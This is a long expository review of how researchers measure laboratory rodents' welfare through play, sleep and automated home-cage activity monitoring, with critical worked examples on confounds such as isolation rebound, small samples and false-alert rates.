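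Rats play more after being kept alone, and many laboratories use this rebound to record more play on video. In *Effects of Maternal Deprivation*, rats spent 3 hours alone before testing in one experiment and 24 hours in another. After a short isolation, most of the play comes in the first 10 minutes, which is the period many laboratories score. The method is useful for comparing groups with identical histories, but the rats play a lot partly because they have just been deprived of company.

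Adult rats play so little that a lack of play means almost nothing. Held and Špinka argue that when play is naturally rare in adults, an occasional bout most likely means that the animal is doing well. A later experiment is hard to reconcile with this. *Playing or fighting?* (Poitras, Ouellette and Pellis, 2025) reports a 21-day crowding experiment on 56 adult female rats. Some lived in stable groups of eight, while others alternated between a day alone and a day in a crowded group whose members kept changing. The rats in unstable groups made more nape contacts and pins, though their pins were shorter. Among these rats, the most playful had heavier adrenal glands than the least playful, which suggests more stress.

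Poitras and colleagues think the short, frequent pins were repeated attempts to settle who was dominant. Rebound could also explain the extra play, since each crowded day followed a day alone. Under either explanation, the pin counts don't show that the rats in unstable groups were happier.

Lack of space can also reduce play. Achterberg, Baars and van Hal (2025) point out in *Evaluation of the effects of enlarged housing on social play* that rats can't run, climb or even stand upright in cages of the legal minimum size. Jirkof and colleagues note that people rarely report play in adult mice in standard cages but often see it in spacious ones. More play in a bigger cage may mean that the animals feel better, or just that they have room to play. The extra room may well make them feel better, but the play count alone can't establish this.

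### How a rebound can look like a better mood

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new kind of cage improves young rats' mood. The researcher records pairs in their usual cages for 10 minutes and counts an average of 4 pins per pair. Each rat then spends a day alone in one of the new cages to get used to it. When the researcher reunites the pairs there, they average 20 pins in 10 minutes. Play has increased fivefold, so the new cage seems to have improved their mood a great deal.

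Two more groups would give a different picture. The figures are invented, but the pattern is what a rebound would produce.

| Group | Pins per minute before | Pins per minute after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cage, after a day alone | 0.4 | 2.0 | +1.6 |
| Usual kind of cage, after a day alone | 0.4 | 1.9 | +1.5 |
| New cage, never separated | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

The day alone accounts for 1.5 of the 1.6 extra pins per minute. That leaves at most 0.1 for the cage, a difference that could easily be chance in a small experiment.

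The best safeguard is a baseline recorded in the home cage over several days before the change in housing, using pairs that stay together throughout. Other pairs should go through the same moves and handling but end up in a clean cage of the usual kind. All the pairs should be the same age, since the amount of play can change within a week or two. Rats from barren cages may make up for lost play when they first get more space, so the researcher should keep recording until any such surge has passed.

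*Puberty Blocker, Leuprolide, Reduces Sex Differences in Rough-and-Tumble Play and Anxiety-like Behavior* shows how to get enough data without isolating rats. Every day while the rats were 27 to 37 days old, the researchers filmed each home cage for five minutes at a time, two and four hours after the lights went off, which gave 110 minutes per cage. They had to move the cage to a table and change its lid each time, a disturbance that a permanently mounted camera would avoid.

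A clear decline in play from such a baseline is good evidence that something is wrong with young rats, provided play hasn't also declined in untreated pairs of the same age. An increase, even one that isn't a rebound, is weaker evidence that their mood has improved, and it needs support from a measure that doesn't depend on play, such as the affective bias test.

### Play without a cortex, and the role of the midbrain

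Rats that have lost their cortex still play, with fairly subtle changes, so the circuits that play depends on must lie mainly deeper in the brain. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) looked for these circuits in the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain (*Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*).

Researchers recorded 85 neurons in five young male rats while an experimenter tickled the rats or let them chase a hand. During belly tickling, 48 neurons fired more than usual and 22 fired less. During chasing, 41 of 82 neurons fired more and 10 fired less. Tickling involves strong touch and little movement by the rat, while chasing involves a lot of movement and no touch. A neuron that responds to both is therefore unlikely to be responding only to touch or only to movement.

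Sixteen neurons fired much more during both activities. They were concentrated in the lateral column, one of four strips that run lengthwise through the region. None were in the two columns nearest the top, which other research links to fear and escape.

The researchers then tickled rats on a raised platform under bright light, which makes rats anxious. The median firing rate of 15 of these neurons fell from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes per second. Gloveli and colleagues argue that the neurons were not simply tracking arousal, since anxious rats are usually highly aroused. This check is useful, but the rats also called much less on the platform. These neurons fire before and during calls, so the drop in calling may explain part of the drop in firing, although leaving out the moments around each call barely changed most neurons' response to tickling.

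Blocking the periaqueductal gray reduced play. Four rats given muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, called less when tickled and were less willing to chase the hand. The drop in calls alone would be weak evidence of reduced play, because this region is part of the pathway that produces calls, so the drop in chasing is more informative. Lidocaine, a local anesthetic, had similar effects in six other rats but also disturbed their movement.

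The researchers used a virus to make neurons in the lateral columns produce a protein that silences them in yellow light. Switching on the light reduced calls during tickling. The play result came from only three treated rats. They played less with another rat than control rats did while the light was on (p = 0.016), but the overall test of whether the two groups changed differently was not significant (p = 0.089). The evidence that rats need the lateral columns to play with each other is therefore preliminary.

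Even if further experiments confirm that the lateral columns of the periaqueductal gray have a role in play, they might organize its movements without producing the pleasure. The periaqueductal gray also helps control attack and escape, whose movements resemble those of play fighting. An emulated rat without a cortex might therefore be able to wrestle with a simulated partner, but this wouldn't show whether it was in a good state.

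### Whether early play changes the response to handling

Rats deprived of play when young often become aggressive with strangers later. They might have learned to dislike rough contact, or they might enjoy it but lack the skill to keep a play fight friendly. Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by restricting play and then tickling the rats.

The researchers divided 53 male Long-Evans rats into three groups at 21 days old. One group played with ordinary partners. Another also had ordinary partners but played under a ceiling that was initially 3 centimeters high, too low for one rat to pin another. The third had normal headroom but played with rats from the less playful Fischer strain. Each rat had one hour of play per working day and was otherwise separated from its partner by wire mesh. Starting when the rats were 35 days old, an experimenter tickled each one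 for two minutes a day in seven or ten sessions.

| Early play | Pins received in 10 minutes of play | 50 kHz calls per tickling session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partner | 17.7 | 176 |
| Low ceiling | 0 | 167 |
| Less playful partner | 11.2 | 143 |

The differences in calls were not significant, and 22 kHz calls did not differ either. Rats that had never been pinned in the low cage still called often when a human pinned them. This suggests that young rats need little or no practice to enjoy being pinned, and that the later aggression of deprived rats has more to do with skill.

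The experiment doesn't rule out a sizable effect of having a less playful partner. Liu and colleagues estimated that it reduced calling by 33 calls per session, with a standard error of about 19. The 95% interval runs from about 70 fewer calls to 3 more, and a drop of 70 would be 40% of the ordinary rats' average. The researchers acknowledge that rebound could also have hidden a loss of enjoyment, because rats that had missed out on play may have been more eager for tickling. Even the control rats could wrestle for only five hours a week, so no group had unrestricted play.

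Evidence also conflicts on whether rats that play more with each other respond more to tickling. Gloveli and colleagues write that the two consistently go together, but Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which calls during tickling did not correlate with pins during play. Until this is settled, a researcher who wants to know how much a rat plays should film it with other rats rather than infer this from its response to tickling.

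## Measuring sleep and interpreting its changes

Adult rats play too little for play to be a useful sign of mood, but they sleep every day, and stress often changes how they sleep. However, the direction of the change differs between experiments, and extra sleep can be a sign that an animal is recovering.

### How researchers tell the sleep stages apart

Rodents have two main sleep stages. In NREM (non-rapid eye movement) sleep, the brain produces large, slow waves. In REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the brain waves are faster and the muscles go limp. Theta waves, at about 6 to 10 cycles per second, are strong both in REM sleep and in waking. To tell the two apart, researchers usually record muscle activity with an electromyogram (EMG) as well as brain waves with an electroencephalogram (EEG).

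*A deep learning software tool for automated sleep staging in rats* (Smith, Milosavljevic et al., 2025) describes the surgery needed to record a rat's sleep. The researchers fixed two electrodes to screws in each rat's skull, stitched two wires into its neck muscle and put a transmitter in its belly, then let it recover for at least a week. The transmitter avoids the need for a cable, which restricts the rat's movement and may alter its sleep.

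A scorer then cuts the recording into epochs of 4 to 10 seconds and labels each one. The rules that Yasugaki, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of 3 Weeks of Water Immersion and Restraint Stress on Sleep*, used for mice are typical:

- **Waking:** high muscle activity and weak slow waves (0.5 to 4 cycles per second).
- **NREM sleep:** low muscle activity and strong slow waves.
- **REM sleep:** even lower muscle activity, and theta waves that are strong compared with slow waves.

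The simplest measure is the total time in each stage. Researchers also count bouts, or unbroken runs of one stage. Sleep is fragmented if it consists of many short bouts, so 12 hours of NREM sleep is more fragmented in 240 bouts averaging three minutes than in 120 bouts averaging six. REM latency is usually the time from falling asleep to the first REM sleep. Yasugaki and colleagues, however, measured only the last stretch of NREM sleep before the first REM bout, so latencies from different laboratories may not be comparable.

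Power is the strength of the waves in a band of frequencies. Slow-wave power during NREM sleep rises after a long time awake, so researchers use it to measure how much an animal needs sleep. Many papers report relative power, a band's share of the total, but this can mislead. Suppose theta waves account for 40 of 100 units of power. If slow waves add another 25 units, theta's share falls from 40% to 32%, although the theta waves have not changed.

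Scoring by hand is slow, and two trained people may label the same epoch differently. Smith and colleagues trained a program to do it from a single EEG signal, without the EMG. They tested it on each of 16 rats in turn after training it on the other 15. For each stage, they combined precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average across the three stages was 87.6%. An earlier program, which used two EEG signals and the EMG, scored an estimated 91% to 94% on other recordings.

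### What sensors outside the body miss

Sleep can also be measured with a camera, which avoids the surgery. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic Genetics Analysis of Sleep in Adult Mice*, built a program that counts a mouse as asleep once it has kept still for at least 40 seconds. If the mouse moves for up to 15 seconds between two periods of sleep, the program counts that as sleep too. They report that it separated sleep from waking about as well as EEG software with manual corrections. The program does not distinguish NREM from REM sleep.

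Breathing is less regular in REM sleep, so a program can use its rhythm to guess the sleep stage. A piezoelectric sensor, which turns pressure into voltage, can lie under the cage floor and pick up the small, rhythmic movements of a sleeping animal's chest. A sealed chamber can detect the same breaths as changes in air pressure, but the animal has to leave its home cage. Identifying the stage from breathing is harder than telling sleep from waking, so it helps to know a system's error rate in REM sleep alone before choosing it.

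A sleep-scoring program can have high overall accuracy and still miss all REM sleep. Greening and McBride (2022) report in *A Review of Equine Sleep* that a house mouse spends about 1.3 hours a day in REM sleep and 11.9 hours in NREM sleep. A program that labeled all REM sleep as NREM sleep, and made no other mistakes, would be correct about 95% of the time, but its average F1 score across wake, NREM and REM would be only about 65%.

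Sensors outside the body can't measure slow-wave or theta power, and they measure sleep fragmentation poorly. The camera program doesn't count brief awakenings or any sleep shorter than 40 seconds, so it could miss much of the fragmented sleep that some stressed mice have.

Stillness is also an uncertain sign of sleep in a stressed animal. *Stress-induced sleep-like inactivity modulates stress susceptibility in mice* reports that mice became inactive after another mouse defeated them, but that two of the brain's main sleep-promoting regions were no more active than usual. The mice may have been lying awake, or they may have been asleep, since other regions can also trigger sleep. An EEG could distinguish these two states, which look the same on camera.

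### What repeated stress does to sleep

Results vary between experiments. In *Chronic antidepressant treatment rescues abnormally reduced REM sleep theta power* (2021), Matsuda, Ozawa and colleagues put rats in the cage of an aggressive rat for ten minutes at a time on ten days out of 14. Yasugaki and colleagues confined mice in tubes standing in water for two hours a day, six days a week. In *Bright light treatment counteracts stress-induced sleep alterations in mice* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues gave mice daily foot shocks, puffs of air and an hour of restraint.

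The other two studies used milder or shorter stress. In *The mPFC molecular clock mediates the effects of sleep deprivation*, Gardner, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025) made mice swim for ten minutes a day on five days. In *REM sleep*, Nollet, Hicks and colleagues (2018) exposed mice to unpredictable mild stressors for nine weeks.

| Experiment | Animals and stress | When recorded | NREM sleep | REM sleep | Other changes |
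|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuda and colleagues | Rats, social defeat for 14 days | A month later | Less | More, and sooner | Weaker theta waves in REM sleep |
| Yasugaki and colleagues | Mice, restraint in water for 3 weeks | Each week, starting just after a session | More | More, mainly in week 1 | Weaker theta waves in REM sleep |
| Huang and colleagues | Mice, shocks, air puffs and restraint for 2 weeks | After the 2 weeks | More | No clear change | Mice fell asleep more often |
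| Gardner and colleagues | Mice, swimming on 5 days | At least 10 days later | More, in shorter bouts | Same total, more bouts | Flatter daily rhythm of slow-wave power |
| Nollet and colleagues | Mice, mild stressors for 9 weeks | Repeatedly during the 9 weeks | Same total, in shorter bouts | More, from day 3 | Stronger theta waves in REM sleep |

Total REM sleep rose in three of the five experiments and fell in none, so an increase in REM sleep is the most consistent sign of stress here. In the mildly stressed mice, the increase appeared by day 3, along with other changes in sleep and before the changes in coat, weight, hormones and behavior that Nollet and colleagues tracked. The University of Surrey's *Stress and dream sleep are linked to pathways of brain cell death* (2019), the press release for the published paper, calls it the first and most distinct consequence of daily mild stress.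 "Most distinct" is debatable, because the condition of the mice's coats, which worsened from day 7, was also among the measures that changed most. A keeper can also inspect a coat without surgery.

Mice with more REM sleep were also worse at shutting down production of the stress hormone corticosterone, even after Nollet and colleagues controlled for whether each mouse had been stressed.

Drug responses are weaker evidence about mood than they seem. A month of the antidepressants imipramine or fluoxetine reversed most of the sleep changes in the defeated rats. But as Matsuda and colleagues point out, virtually all antidepressants suppress REM sleep anyway, so a fall in REM sleep doesn't show that a treated rat feels better.

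The recovery of theta waves is more interesting because it took a month of fluoxetine rather than a week, and antidepressants also need time to make defeated mice sociable again. Across 16 rats, those with stronger theta waves spent more time near other rats (a correlation of about 0.6). However, Matsuda and colleagues pooled unstressed, stressed and treated rats, so differences between these groups could produce the correlation even if theta waves and sociability were unrelated within each group. Theta power was also one of seven sleep measures they tested, and its p-value of 0.013 would not pass the standard correction for seven tests (0.05 / 7, or about 0.007).

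### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers recorded at different times. Yasugaki and colleagues followed mice for 45 hours after a stress session. The mice had more NREM sleep than at baseline about 18 hours after the session, but less at about 33 hours. A researcher who recorded for only three hours could have found either an increase or a decrease. *Effects of Social Defeat Stress on Sleep in Mice* describes a similar sequence, in which defeat kept mice awake for several hours, and then their slow waves became stronger, as they do after any long period awake.

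How long sleep stays abnormal after stress also varies. Matsuda and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats had more REM sleep during the second week of mild stress, but it returned to normal once the stress ended. Their own rats still slept abnormally a month after the last defeat. The defeats may have done more lasting harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only four to six rats.

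The severity of the stress might explain the conflicting results on theta waves, which became weaker after defeat and after restraint in water but stronger after mild stress. Matsuda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which repeated immobilization weakened theta waves in some rats. But this explanation depends on a single experiment with mild stress, and differences in how the laboratories calculated power could also have contributed.

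Stressed mice often sleep more, but stress hormones don't explain why. *Acute or Chronic Exposure to Corticosterone Promotes Wakefulness in Mice* reports that mice given the stress hormone corticosterone for up to 28 days stayed awake more. So some other effect of stress must outweigh the hormone's effect in the experiments where sleep increased.

Lighting can also change the result. Huang and colleagues found that bright light reduced the extra NREM sleep in stressed mice, and they traced the effect to a pathway from the visual part of the thalamus. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same stressor and find different amounts of sleep if one room was brighter.

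### When more sleep is a sign of recovery

*A specific circuit in the midbrain detects stress and induces restorative sleep* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against treating extra sleep as a symptom. After aggressive mice had attacked them for an hour, mice fell asleep sooner than usual and had more NREM and REM sleep for five hours. Those left to sleep soon became less anxious, and their corticosterone returned to normal within an hour. Mice kept awake for four hours stayed anxious, and their corticosterone stayed high.

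Keeping a mouse awake may itself be stressful. *Sleep deprivation and stress*, a review, notes that the effects of lost sleep are difficult to separate from those of the stress hormones that accompany it. Yu and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They kept some mice awake while lowering their corticosterone with a drug, and the mice remained anxious. In other mice, they destroyed the cells that cause the extra sleep, which prevented it without disturbing the animals.

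These cells release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other neurons. They are in the ventral tegmental area, as are the dopamine neurons that start 50 kHz calls. They receive signals about the attack from several regions, including the periaqueductal gray, and stay more active for hours afterward. Without these cells, defeated mice got no extra sleep and stayed anxious. Activating the cells while keeping the mice awake did not reduce their anxiety, so the sleep itself seems to matter. But destroying the cells also reduced ordinary sleep, so those mice may have been short of sleep before the attack.

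Sleep also seems to protect mice during longer periods of defeat. In *Non-rapid eye movement sleep determines resilience to social stress*, Bush, Donnay and colleagues exposed male mice to ten days of attacks and called a mouse resilient if it still approached an unfamiliar mouse afterward. Sleep increased only in the resilient mice. In a separate test, four of eight mice allowed to sleep normally were resilient, compared with none of seven kept awake for eight hours a day. If sleep had made no difference, all four resilient mice would have been in the normal-sleep group about 5% of the time, so this result alone is suggestive at best.

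Bush and colleagues strengthened the case with the reverse experiment, activating sleep-promoting neurons to give another group of defeated mice nearly two extra hours of NREM sleep a day. All of these mice were resilient, compared with half of the controls. The treated mice also lost about half an hour of REM sleep a day, which could explain part of the benefit.

A keeper would be wrong to infer from these resilient mice's extra sleep that they were coping badly, but extra NREM sleep sometimes accompanies a bad state. Huang and colleagues traced the extra sleep in their stressed mice to the lateral habenula, a region that responds to unpleasant events. When they activated its neurons every day for two weeks, with no other stressor, the mice had more NREM sleep, lost some of their preference for sugar water and gave up sooner when forced to swim.

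Both findings could be right, since sleep might help a mouse recover from one bad hour but not from two weeks of shocks. The extra sleep might even have been helping Huang and colleagues' mice. We can't distinguish between these possibilities from total sleep time, and finer measures may not help either. The mice that Gardner and colleagues made swim showed signs of depression, and their daily rhythm of slow-wave power became flatter. In Bush and colleagues' study, that rhythm became flatter only in the resilient mice.

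The effect of stress on sleep also depends on the type of stress. Yu and colleagues report that restraint and a change of cage, both of which can cause insomnia, did not activate the cells that produce restorative sleep. A mouse that sleeps normally after being restrained may therefore still have been stressed.

Lack of sleep can even make an animal seem less depressed. Gardner and colleagues kept their swim-stressed mice awake for six hours, and the mice then struggled for longer when forced to swim or hung by the tail, which researchers usually interpret as an antidepressant effect. The effect was gone a day later, after the mice had slept. Similarly, more than half of people with depression improve within hours of a therapeutic night without sleep, though most relapse after sleeping. Lack of sleep might also have made the mice restless, which could explain why they struggled more while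 Yu and colleagues' sleep-deprived mice seemed more anxious.

### Whether sleep can reveal a good mood

Nearly all of this evidence comes from making animals' lives worse, but the control groups in Yu and colleagues' experiment provide limited evidence about pleasant events. Some mice spent an hour running voluntarily on a wheel, and others spent it with a harmless young mouse. Neither group slept more than usual afterward. Mice often seek out both activities, so an enjoyable hour may not change their total sleep time.

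Improving an animal's conditions may help it sleep by removing disturbances. *Can Sleep and Resting Behaviours Be Used as Indicators of Welfare* (Owczarczak-Garstecka and Burman, 2016) cites research in which laboratory rats that slept more gained more weight and had lighter adrenal glands, which suggests less stress. Rats whose sleep was disturbed by cage cleaning and other routines groomed themselves less, used their enrichment less and were more aggressive. These findings are a good reason to let rats sleep undisturbed, but they don't show that a contented rat sleeps differently from one in a neutral state.

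Comparisons of dogs in different housing do not clearly show whether better mood goes with more or less sleep. Owczarczak-Garstecka and Burman report figures from earlier studies in which dogs entering a barren research facility slept for more than 80% of the night, while dogs in an enriched facility slept for 60% to 71%. If enrichment improved the dogs' mood, better mood went with less sleep. But these were different dogs in different studies, some with very few animals, and dogs new to a facility may sleep unusually.

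Owczarczak-Garstecka and Burman also compared sleep with judgment bias in shelter dogs. The dogs learned that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another was empty, then saw bowls in between. Dogs that rested more during the day, lying down with their eyes open, ran faster to the ambiguous bowl. They also showed less repetitive behavior, and staff more often described them as relaxed. Time asleep showed no such relationship, but only 12 dogs had both sleep and judgment bias data, so the study could easily have missed a relationship. In a noisy shelter, resting may show that a dog feels safe, whereas a mouse resting in a quiet laboratory may be ill.

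An observer can learn something about a horse's REM sleep from its posture. Greening and McBride explain that horses get nearly all their REM sleep lying down, because their muscles go limp. If a horse drifts into REM sleep standing up, its forelegs buckle. A horse that never lies down is therefore probably short of REM sleep, perhaps because it is in pain or does not feel safe. Mice and rats lie down for every stage of sleep, so their posture is much less informative.

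Sleep also varies too much between species to use one as a standard for another. Horses sleep for less than four hours a day and mice for about 13. Greening and McBride link short sleep partly to body size and the risk of being eaten, which shaped how each species' sleep evolved. A keeper can't use either factor to judge whether a particular horse is unhappy.

No study has yet shown that a sleep measure can identify a rodent in a good mood. To test a measure, researchers could record sleep before and after moving healthy animals to better cages, and use a choice test to check whether the animals' mood had changed. As in experiments on play, they would also need a control group that was moved in the same way, but not to better cages.

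### Comparing an animal with its own baseline

Sleep varies widely even among undisturbed animals of one species. In *A data-driven measure of REM sleep propensity for human and rodent sleep*, Akhavan, Ginsberg and colleagues (2026) found that mice averaged 5.0 bouts of REM sleep an hour during the light phase, with a standard deviation of 1.7 between recordings. If the values were roughly normally distributed, about 95% of recordings would fall between 1.6 and 8.5 bouts an hour. A mouse that usually had 4 bouts an hour could have twice as many and still be within that range.

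A norm also depends on how researchers calculate it. In rats, Akhavan and colleagues found an average of 4.4 minutes of NREM sleep between REM bouts when they gave every recording equal weight, but 2.8 minutes when they gave every gap between bouts equal weight.

How much it helps to compare an animal with its own baseline instead depends on the intraclass correlation, *r*, which here is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between animals. With *k* days of baseline, the ordinary variation in one animal's change, as a fraction of the ordinary variation between animals, is:

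√[(1 − *r*)(1 + 1/*k*)]

Nollet and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of about 0.47 for the share of sleep that mice spent in REM. With one day of baseline, the formula gives 1.03, so a single day is no better than a reliable norm. With five days it gives 0.80, a modest improvement. Theta and slow-wave power were more stable, with correlations of at least 0.67, so five days of baseline give 0.63 or less. The advantage of a baseline is greater in practice, because a published norm usually comes from another laboratory with different animals, lighting and scoring.

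With a short baseline, ordinary variation in sleep can look like an effect of stress. Owczarczak-Garstecka and Burman describe an experiment in which immobilization increased NREM sleep in rats that had slept little beforehand and reduced it in rats that had slept a lot. This may reflect different ways of coping, but a rat that happens to sleep little on the baseline day will probably sleep more on another day even without stress. A longer baseline reduces this problem, and recording unstressed rats on the same days shows how much sleep changes without stress.

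Recording unstressed animals also helps rule out equipment problems. Yasugaki and colleagues compared each stressed mouse with its own baseline, and recorded unstressed mice three and six weeks after surgery. Sleep did not change in the unstressed mice, so aging electrodes probably did not cause the changes in the stressed group.

A measure that Akhavan and colleagues studied, called REM propensity, could make changes in REM sleep easier to interpret. It is the probability that an animal which has had *t* seconds of NREM sleep since its last REM bout will enter REM sleep within the next Δ seconds of NREM sleep. If *F*(*t*) is the share of gaps between REM bouts that contain no more than *t* seconds of NREM sleep, then:

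*P*(*t*, Δ) = [*F*(*t* + Δ) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)]

For example, suppose that 60 of a mouse's 100 gaps contain more than five minutes of NREM sleep, and 15 of those 60 end within the next minute of NREM sleep. The mouse's propensity at five minutes is 15/60, or 25%. In mice, rats and people, the propensity rises as NREM sleep builds up, reaches a peak and then falls.

A stressed mouse may have more REM sleep simply because it spends more time in NREM sleep, from which it enters REM. In that case, its propensity to enter REM after a given amount of NREM sleep need not rise. If it did, the stress would have made the mouse enter REM more readily. Akhavan and colleagues did not study stress, so whether this propensity tracks mood is an open question. Estimating it also takes a lot of data. A 12-hour light phase has about 60 gaps, 36 of them longer than five minutes. An estimate of 25% from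 those 36 would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which a week of recording would reduce to less than 3.

A researcher who wants to use sleep as a sign of mood should record a baseline of at least five days, cover the full 24 hours each day, and keep the lighting the same from day to day. A rise in REM sleep or sleep fragmentation that lasts several days and does not appear in untreated animals in the same room is a good reason to look for stress, illness or pain. If total sleep rises after a stressful event, the researcher should let the animal sleep and check over the following days whether its other behavior returns to normal.

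## Monitoring activity automatically in the home cage

Mice and rats do most of their moving at night, when few people are around to see it. Eswaraka, Gommet and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhanced health evaluation in mice using continuous home-cage monitoring and machine learning* that technicians at Rutgers University in New Jersey spent 4 to 8 seconds on each cage during the daily health check. The checks took place in the daytime, when many of the mice were asleep inside their nests. A sensor can monitor the same cage every night for months, and this long baseline makes it good at detecting that something has changed. It is much less good at showing that the change is one of mood.

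### What each sensor records

The simplest sensors measure total movement in the cage. Tecniplast's Digital Ventilated Cage sits on a board with 12 electrodes. A mouse moving above an electrode changes the electrode's capacitance, which the board measures four times a second. Nests and shelters don't block the signal the way they would block a camera's view, and the data take up little storage space. But the board can't distinguish individual mice.

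| Sensor | What it yields | Can it follow one animal in a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor capacitance | Total movement, daily rhythm, which parts of the cage are in use | No |
| Video | Distance, posture, grooming, climbing, nest building, social distance | Yes, if the software can tell the animals apart |
| Identity tag under the skin | Which animal is near which antenna, and so its visits, rough distance and company | Yes |
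| Implanted transmitter | Movement, often with heart rate and temperature | Yes, if the receiver can separate the signals |
| Running wheel | Distance run, speed, time of day | Only with tags |
| Food scale | Size and timing of meals | Only with tags |

An identity tag is a small chip that an antenna reads when the animal comes close. Injecting one takes a moment, whereas implanting a transmitter requires surgery. Tremoleda, Brønstad and colleagues note in *Challenges and expectations on the use of automated home cage monitoring* (2026) that mice that look alike may need tags before a system can follow them individually. One system that follows individuals is the Home Cage Analyser, described in NC3Rs' *Evolution of behavioural monitoring technologies* (2023). Another is Envision, which reports distance, drinking, feeding and social distance for each mouse, according to The Jackson Laboratory.

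Keeping each animal alone also solves the identification problem, but it deprives the animal of company. Mueller, Tir and colleagues (2025) did this in *The SnackerTracker* to test a food scale whose parts cost about £120, and most wheel-running studies do it too.

Even precise measurements can be hard to interpret. Two mice a few centimeters apart may be huddling or fighting. A mouse that covers 400 meters by night and 100 by day does 80% of its moving at night. If illness halves the nighttime distance, that share falls to 67%, which looks like a disturbed daily rhythm even though the mouse's daytime activity hasn't changed.

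### An alarm for sick mice, tested at three sites

Eswaraka and colleagues analyzed past floor-sensor records from 1,367 cages at Rutgers University, the Swiss university EPFL and the drug company Sanofi in France. For each cage's 12 hours of darkness, their program calculated several measures of activity, including the amount, timing and location of movement. It compared each measure with the same cage's previous seven days and flagged the cage if enough of them had changed.

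The team tried three settings, meant to flag at most 5%, 15% and 30% of normal nights, and preferred the middle one. They checked the alerts against 336 cases of illness, injury or death that staff had recorded. At Rutgers, the middle setting flagged 50% of the cases on the day staff recorded them. When the team also counted alerts from the six days before, detection across the three sites rose to between 80% and 91%.

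The program did best when movement stopped altogether. Within the longer window, it flagged 93% of the 71 cases at EPFL in which staff had found a mouse dead. It flagged only 57% of skin problems and 62% of fighting cases at Rutgers. These problems may not change how much a mouse moves until they are severe. In a group, the normal activity of healthy mice can also mask a sick one.

Some of the researchers work for Tecniplast, whose *AI and Continuous Monitoring* (2026) presents the study as a collaboration between the company and the three institutions, so the paper's claim that the sensor is a "superior predictor of animal health compared with human observation" deserves scrutiny. The study couldn't establish this, because the cases were by definition the ones people had found. A fair comparison would need a vet to examine every mouse on randomly chosen days, whether or not anyone had noticed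 a problem.

Staff were not especially good at spotting illness either. Recorded cases peaked on the days when they changed the cages and handled the mice, and dropped steeply at weekends at Rutgers and EPFL. Some of the program's "false" alerts may therefore have flagged real illnesses that nobody saw.

### How many alerts point to a sick mouse

Illness is rare on any given night, so even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alerts than true ones. The Rutgers figures show by how much. There were 42 recorded cases in 51,094 nightly evaluations, and the middle setting flagged 9% of normal nights. The following calculation assumes that each case counts on one night only, that every other alert is false, and that the 50% detection rate applies to all 42 cases:

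True alerts: 42 × 0.50 = 21

False alerts: (51,094 − 42) × 0.09 ≈ 4,595

Share of alerts that are true: 21 / (21 + 4,595) ≈ 1 in 220

The number of cases is a little uncertain. The loosest setting reportedly caught 42.2% of the Rutgers cases, but 42.2% of 42 is not a whole number. Both percentages would fit if there were 64 cases, and about one alert in 145 would then be true.

The alerts are still informative. A cage picked at random on a random night had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being a recorded case, and illness was five or six times as likely in a cage with an alert. The workload is also manageable, since 4,616 alerts over 322 days is about 14 a day out of roughly 160 cages. A technician could examine those 14 cages properly, although that means disturbing the mice. *Emerging Role of Translational Digital Biomarkers Within Home Cage Monitoring Technologies* cites evidence that weighing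 mice or changing their cage can raise their stress hormone levels and daytime activity for at least 24 hours.

The longer window makes an alert more likely to be true, but by less than the rise in detection suggests. If the program caught 80% to 91% of the 42 cases and each detected case counts as one true alert, about one alert in 120 to 140 is true. If each detected case set off three alerts during the week, about one in 40 to 45 would be true.

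A longer window also gives the program more chances to be right by luck. If a healthy cage has a 9% chance of a false alert each night, and the nights are independent, its chance of at least one false alert in seven nights is 1 − 0.91⁷, or 48%. The same calculation gives higher figures for the other sites.

| Site | Cages | Recorded cases | Normal nights flagged | Healthy cages flagged at least once in seven nights, if nights are independent |
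|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | 588 | 42 | 9% | 48% |
| EPFL | 374 | 229 | 18% | 75% |
| Sanofi | 405 | 65 | 21% | 81% |

These chance rates make detecting 80% to 91% of cases much less impressive, and at Sanofi the result might be little better than luck. The true chance rates are probably somewhat lower, because false alerts are likely to cluster in restless cages, but the clustering can't be very strong because the baseline soon adjusts to a cage that stays restless. Eswaraka and colleagues could settle this by reporting how often healthy cages were flagged over the same seven nights. Until then, the same-day result from Rutgers, 50% against 9%, is better evidence that the sensor detects illness.

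### Activity can rise, fall or stay the same

An alarm can respond to any change in activity, but using activity to measure mood requires knowing whether a rise or a fall is bad, and the direction is not consistent. Pérez-Pérez, Maihöfner and colleagues (2026), in *Activity as a readout parameter for neurobehavioral research and severity assessment*, compared activity data from 23 studies of mice and rats by a German research consortium. Activity fell after most kinds of surgery and in animals with colitis, late-stage brain tumors or a condition like Parkinson's disease. It rose, by at least one method, in several models of epilepsy, in deafened rats and in all three genetic disorders they examined. Activity did not change in other cases, including in rats attached to a recording cable, which might be expected to bother them.

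The team pooled results where they had enough comparisons. An odds ratio above 1 means observers noted abnormal activity more often in the affected animals. The open-field figures are differences in distance moved in an unfamiliar arena, in standard deviations. A minus sign means less movement. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Routine clinical score (odds ratio) | Detailed neurological score (odds ratio) | Open field (standard deviations) |
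|---|---|---|---|
| Just after surgery | 10.6 (6.3 to 17.9) | 2.0 (1.0 to 4.0) | −0.79 (−1.09 to −0.49) |
| Induced diseases | Not pooled | 17.0 (5.3 to 55.2) | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Genetic diseases | Not pooled | 11.5 (3.4 to 39.1) | +3.29 (2.18 to 4.39) |

The figures for disease are probably too large. Where a study had measured activity several times, Pérez-Pérez and colleagues used the time point with the largest significant effect, which favors peaks that arose by chance. The direction of the effects also depends on which diseases the consortium studied. A collection with more gut disease and less epilepsy could well have shown a fall in activity.

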